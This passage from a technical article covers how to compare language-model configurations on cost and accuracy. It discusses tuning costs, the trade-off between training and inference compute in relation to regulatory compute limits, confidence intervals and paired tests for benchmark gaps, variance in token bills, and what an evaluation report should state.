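A comparison should include the cost of tuning for anyone who would pay it in practice. Aali and colleagues leave out this one-off cost, which is reasonable for a busy service. But for someone with only 1,000 queries, a $10 tuning search would cost five times as much as running the large model with a zero-shot prompt, so the untuned score is the relevant one. The search also needs solved examples. The researchers had thousands for some benchmarks, but a company that had to label its own might spend far more on labeling than on the search.

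Tuning produces a longer prompt, which adds computation to every query but doesn't necessarily cancel a small model's advantage. Qwen3 4B uses about 14 trillion operations to read 1,800 extra tokens, while a 70-billion-parameter model uses 42 trillion for a 300-token exchange without them.

### Training compute traded for inference

Compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2023, puts prompts and model sizes on one scale. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to match the improvement from a new prompt or technique.

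Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. If both models in the worked example learned from the same text, the large one took ten times as much compute to train, and scores 20 points more with a zero-shot prompt. Assuming that accuracy rises steadily with each multiplication of compute, a gain of g points has a compute-equivalent gain of

10^(g/20)

Eight examples add 10 points to the small model, then, which is equivalent to a 3.2-fold increase in training compute, and reasoning adds 18 points, equivalent to a 7.9-fold increase. On the large model, the same eight examples add only 4 points, equivalent to a 1.6-fold increase, so each figure applies only to one model and one benchmark. These figures also leave out the added inference compute, which recurs with every query. Reasoning multiplies the small model's FLOPs per query by almost nine.

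*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates how much inference it takes to replace training. It groups published benchmark results by the models' training compute and finds how many tokens each group needed to reach 70% on GPQA-Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, which would be a 25-fold increase. But the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both figures are within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated earlier.

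The estimate rests on a single score on one benchmark, and it counts tokens instead of operations. The models with less training are probably smaller, so each of their tokens takes less computation. If they had a third of the active parameters, the 14-fold increase in tokens would be less than a 5-fold increase in arithmetic. The rate at which extra tokens make up for less training also varies with the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b. On a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on a customer-service benchmark the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one.

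Model developers face the same trade-off when they decide what size of model to train. A model with N parameters that learns from D tokens takes 6ND operations to train and 2N for each token it later processes, so inference has used as much compute as training after 3D tokens, whatever the model's size. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach that point after processing 45 trillion. The developer in the worked example, who sends a million zero-shot queries a day, would need almost 500 years to process that many, but a provider with many customers could do it quickly. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) examines how best to divide compute between training and repeated attempts. It recommends small models trained on far more text than usual, because a small model uses less compute on each attempt. The paper defines success as at least one correct attempt,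 so this advice also depends on a good checker.

The exchange rate between training and inference compute matters to regulators because some proposals limit training compute, which is easier to define in advance than a dangerous ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². If more inference can replace training, a model below the limit could perform like one above it. Toby Ord has raised the possibility that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match one trained with 10²⁷.

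Ruiloba Portilla considers that unlikely. In the published results, scores levelled off as token use grew, and models with more training did better however many tokens they used. But a limit on training compute would still need a safety margin. If reasoning helps as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, as Ruiloba Portilla reports for three benchmarks, a limit that ignores reasoning would be ten times too high for models that reason.

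The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts, which help most where success is easy to recognise. An attacker can tell when they have broken into a computer system, so a limit based on single attempts could underestimate what they can do with a small model.

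## Uncertainty, and what a report should state

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its designers could have asked, so a score on it is an estimate. If the developer in the worked example had used 1,000 other questions of the same kind, the five accuracies would have come out slightly different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the typical size of this variation, called the standard error. For an accuracy p measured on n questions, it is

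standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The large zero-shot configuration scored 80% on 1,000 questions, so its standard error is 1.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 77.5% to 82.5%. About 95% of such intervals contain the true accuracy.

The small model with reasoning scored 78%, also with a standard error of 1.3 points. If the two configurations had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be √(1.3² + 1.3²), or about 1.8 points. The 2-point gap would then be only about one standard error, with an interval from −1.6 to 5.6, so the small model could well be more accurate.

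### Pairing answers by question

Both configurations actually answered the same questions. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Let d be the share of questions that exactly one of the two gets right, and g the gap between their accuracies. The standard error of the gap is then

√((d − g²) ÷ n)

| Questions that only one gets right | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
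|---:|---:|---:|
| 332 (unrelated answers) | 1.8 points | −1.6 to 5.6 |
| 160 | 1.3 points | −0.5 to 4.5 |
| 80 | 0.9 points | 0.3 to 3.7 |

The middle row is a reasonable guess when only the two scores are known. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a gap is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's own accuracy. By Miller's sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points requires about 3,100 questions with pairing and about 6,500 without.

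The interval in the middle row includes zero, so the large zero-shot configuration probably but not certainly dominates the small one with reasoning. The developer can still choose, because even if the small model with reasoning were half a point more accurate, it would cost $2.10 more per 1,000 queries, or 42 cents for each extra correct answer. Adding eight examples to the large model costs about 20 cents for each extra correct answer.

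These formulas assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. When Miller treated the questions on each passage as a group, the standard error for one model was three times as large as the simple formula gave.

Comparing many configurations also produces chance findings. Five configurations make ten pairs, and with ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false difference would be 40%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers Holm's procedure as a correction. The smallest of the ten p-values must be below 0.5% instead of 5%, the next below 0.56%, and so on until one fails.

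### Repeating the answers

Some of the error comes from chance in the answers, since a configuration may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Wang found that, at ordinary temperatures, this error is typically larger than the error from the choice of questions in paired comparisons of models. Averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces it. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. A paired test lowers this threshold to 8 points, and a paired test with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

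*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran ten prompting strategies 30 times each on the same small model. On HotpotQA, the best strategy outscored its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs, so comparing one run of each would often have been misleading. Scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7. Miller also advises against setting the temperature to zero, because the model may then always get a question right if it had a 60% chance before, and always get it wrong if it had a 40% chance. The variation then lies between questions, where averaging over repeated runs can't remove it.

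Repeating an evaluation is expensive. Hugging Face estimates that running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to $320,000. An evaluator who can pay for a fixed number of answers should use them on new questions first, because new questions reduce both the error from the choice of questions and the error from variation between answers to the same question. Repeats make sense once the questions run out. The spread between repeated runs is an incomplete margin of error, because every run uses the same questions.

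### Why ratios have wide intervals

The figure of $0.20 per extra correct answer comes from dividing an extra $8 per 1,000 queries by 40 extra correct answers, a gain of 4 percentage points. Without pairing the two prompts' results by question, the 95% interval for the gain is 0.6 to 7.4 points, so each extra correct answer could cost from $0.11 to $1.26. If exactly one of the two prompts succeeds on 160 questions, pairing narrows the range to $0.12 to $0.52.

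The average cost per correct answer is much more certain. For the large model with examples, it is $11.90 per 1,000 correct answers, with an interval of $11.59 to $12.24. A two-point error in the denominator changes the ratio much less when the denominator is 84 points than when it is 4.

With only 500 questions, the unpaired interval for the gain would run from −0.8 to 8.8 points. The cost of an extra correct answer would then be at least 9 cents with no upper limit, and the examples might be reducing accuracy. In such cases it's better to report the gain and the extra cost separately, or to use the net benefit. If an error costs $1, the net benefit of the examples is $40 − $8 = $32 per 1,000 queries, with a paired interval of $7 to $57.

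### Noise in the bill

Cost also varies between runs of the same problem. In their study of price reversals, Chen and colleagues sent each of 60 competition problems to three reasoning models six times. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and in the most extreme case it used 9.7 times as many. For a single problem, the standard deviation was typically 29% of the mean.

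Over 1,000 queries, that source of variation averages out to less than 1% of the bill. Differences between queries add more uncertainty. On several tasks, the standard deviation of GPT-5.2's cost across queries was more than twice the mean. If the standard deviation is twice the mean, the standard error of the average cost is 6% of the mean with 1,000 queries and 37% with 30.

A few very long answers can account for much of the total output tokens. Ge (2026), in *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, tested models that read long documents as images, which takes fewer input tokens than text but makes the models reason for longer. On three of the models, the longest tenth of the answers used 51 to 61% of all output tokens. Difficult questions are only part of the reason, because after one such answer, the next attempt at the same question was in the longest tenth only about half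 the time. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) reports that when individual prompts were sent 100 times each, some of them got a few answers far longer than the rest.

Suppose that 900 of the small model's 1,000 reasoned answers take 1,000 tokens and the other 100 take 11,000. The mean is still 2,000, as in the worked example:

| Statistic | Output tokens | Cost of 1,000 queries of that length | Time for a single user |
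|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median | 1,000 | $2.10 | 4 seconds |
| Mean | 2,000 | $4.10 | 8 seconds |
| 95th percentile | 11,000 | $22.10 | 44 seconds |

The mean determines the bill. A developer who budgeted with the median would think the small model with reasoning costs about the same as the large zero-shot configuration, when the small model costs twice as much. The median is the right figure for a typical answer, and *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) uses it to measure how wordy chatbots are. A high percentile shows whether the system will meet a deadline.

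With 1,000 queries, the 95% interval for this bill is $3.73 to $4.47. A pilot of 20 queries would have a 12% chance of containing no long answers, in which case the estimated cost would be about half the true value.

An output limit can make both measured cost and measured accuracy too low. On one counting task in Ge's tests, about a quarter of Kimi-K3's answers from images reached the 16,000-token limit while the model was still reasoning, so the measured token count is a lower bound. In a test described in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 changed almost no answers and added only 2.9 tokens to the average length. An evaluator should therefore calculate cost from the tokens used, not from the limit.

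Leaving out extreme results can also change the average. Wani and colleagues excluded a comparison in which Grok 4.20 wrote 870,000 tokens without reasoning and 48,000 with it. The model had probably got stuck. Excluding the comparison is reasonable when studying the effect of reasoning, but not when estimating a bill.

### A joint interval for cost and accuracy

Separate intervals for cost and accuracy don't show how often one configuration beats another on both. Hard questions tend to produce answers that are both long and wrong, so the two errors are related. The bootstrap, a method based on resampling, takes this into account:

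1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take the results and costs of every configuration together. If there are several runs, draw from those too.
3. Recalculate the accuracies, costs, gaps and ratios.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

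If questions come in groups, the evaluator should draw whole groups. In the worked example, with 160 questions that only one configuration gets right, the large zero-shot configuration would be both cheaper and more accurate than the small one with reasoning in about 94% of the samples.

Ge used this method to compare reading images with reading text. With Kimi-K3 on QuALITY, a reading test, images cut the bill by 13% (interval 10 to 16%) and accuracy by 2.2 points (1.5 to 3.0). On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long documents, the estimated saving was 1.5%, but the interval ran from a saving of 3.6% to an increase of 0.5%, so images may not have reduced the bill. Accuracy on LongBench fell by 0.7 points (0.2 to 1.2).

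The same method works for a whole frontier. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) recalculates frontiers of accuracy against reasoning tokens for 10,000 samples. Its 95% intervals apply to each budget separately, so the chance that they contain the entire frontier is below 95%.

Resampling doesn't remove the bias from picking the best of many noisy scores. Guan and colleagues interrupted models at many stages of their reasoning and had them answer 16 times at each. Accuracy at the best stage was on average 9.0 points higher than at the end. With only four answers at each stage, the difference would have been 11.1 points. A frontier also consists of the best measured scores, so its accuracies are probably a little too high.

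### How results age

Prices go out of date before the other figures in a report, but a reader who has the token counts can recalculate the cost with new prices. Chen and colleagues made this possible by publishing their prices with the date, February 28, 2026, and stating that they had not used prompt caching.

A new tokenizer is harder to correct for. If a model's next version splits the same text into 20% more tokens, the bill rises by 20% even if the price per token stays the same, and a reader can't tell this from the old token counts. If the evaluator saved the text, a later reader can recount the tokens in the prompts and visible answers, but not in the hidden reasoning.

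Providers also update models and their default settings, sometimes under the same name. A dated version such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, one of the models in Ge's study, identifies what the evaluator tested. Once a provider retires a version, nobody can repeat the test, and the saved outputs are the only remaining evidence.

Benchmarks become less reliable as their questions and answers leak into training data. A model that has memorised an answer may also need less reasoning to give it, so leakage can make a model look cheaper as well as more accurate. Keeping some questions secret helps, but Hugging Face notes that 12 of the 17 agent benchmarks Princeton researchers examined had no adequate set of secret tasks. Few-shot prompts can also cause leakage if a developer takes the worked examples from the test questions. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard removed a few-shot agent in December 2025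 after finding leaked data in its logs.

Most of these problems are easier to handle if the evaluator publishes one row for each question and run, with the result, the number of tokens of each kind, the number of calls and the time taken. The worked example would have 5,000 rows. A reader could use them to apply new prices, redraw the frontier, choose a different price of error, pair the answers with those of a newer model and calculate intervals. Wang wants leaderboards to release such data, ideally with several answers per question. Hugging Face recommends a shared format called Every Eval Ever, so that other groups don't have to pay to repeat the same runs.

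### What to report

A report on cost and accuracy should include:

- The exact prompt, with its worked examples and the method of retrieving documents, plus the dated model version, temperature and reasoning effort. Without these, a reader doesn't know which configuration the score belongs to.
- Token counts by kind: ordinary input, input written to the cache, input read from the cache, visible output and reasoning. Providers charge different prices for them, so a reader can't update a bill from the total alone.
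- The price of each kind of token, with the provider and the date.
- Whether caching was on, and how much of the input came from the cache, since caching can change which configuration is cheaper.
- The number of attempts per question, including failed ones, who or what checked the answers, and what the checking cost. A cost per correct answer also needs a note on whether it divides the totals or averages over problems, because the two can rank models in opposite orders.
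- The hardware, software and batch size, where known. Measurements of time and energy mean little without them.
- The budget limit, what counts towards it, and how many answers it cut off. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, count input, output and reasoning tokens, but not those of the model that marks the answers.
- Results for each question, and intervals for accuracy, cost and the gaps between configurations. The report should say how many questions and runs the intervals are based on, whether the questions come in groups, and which results the evaluator left out.
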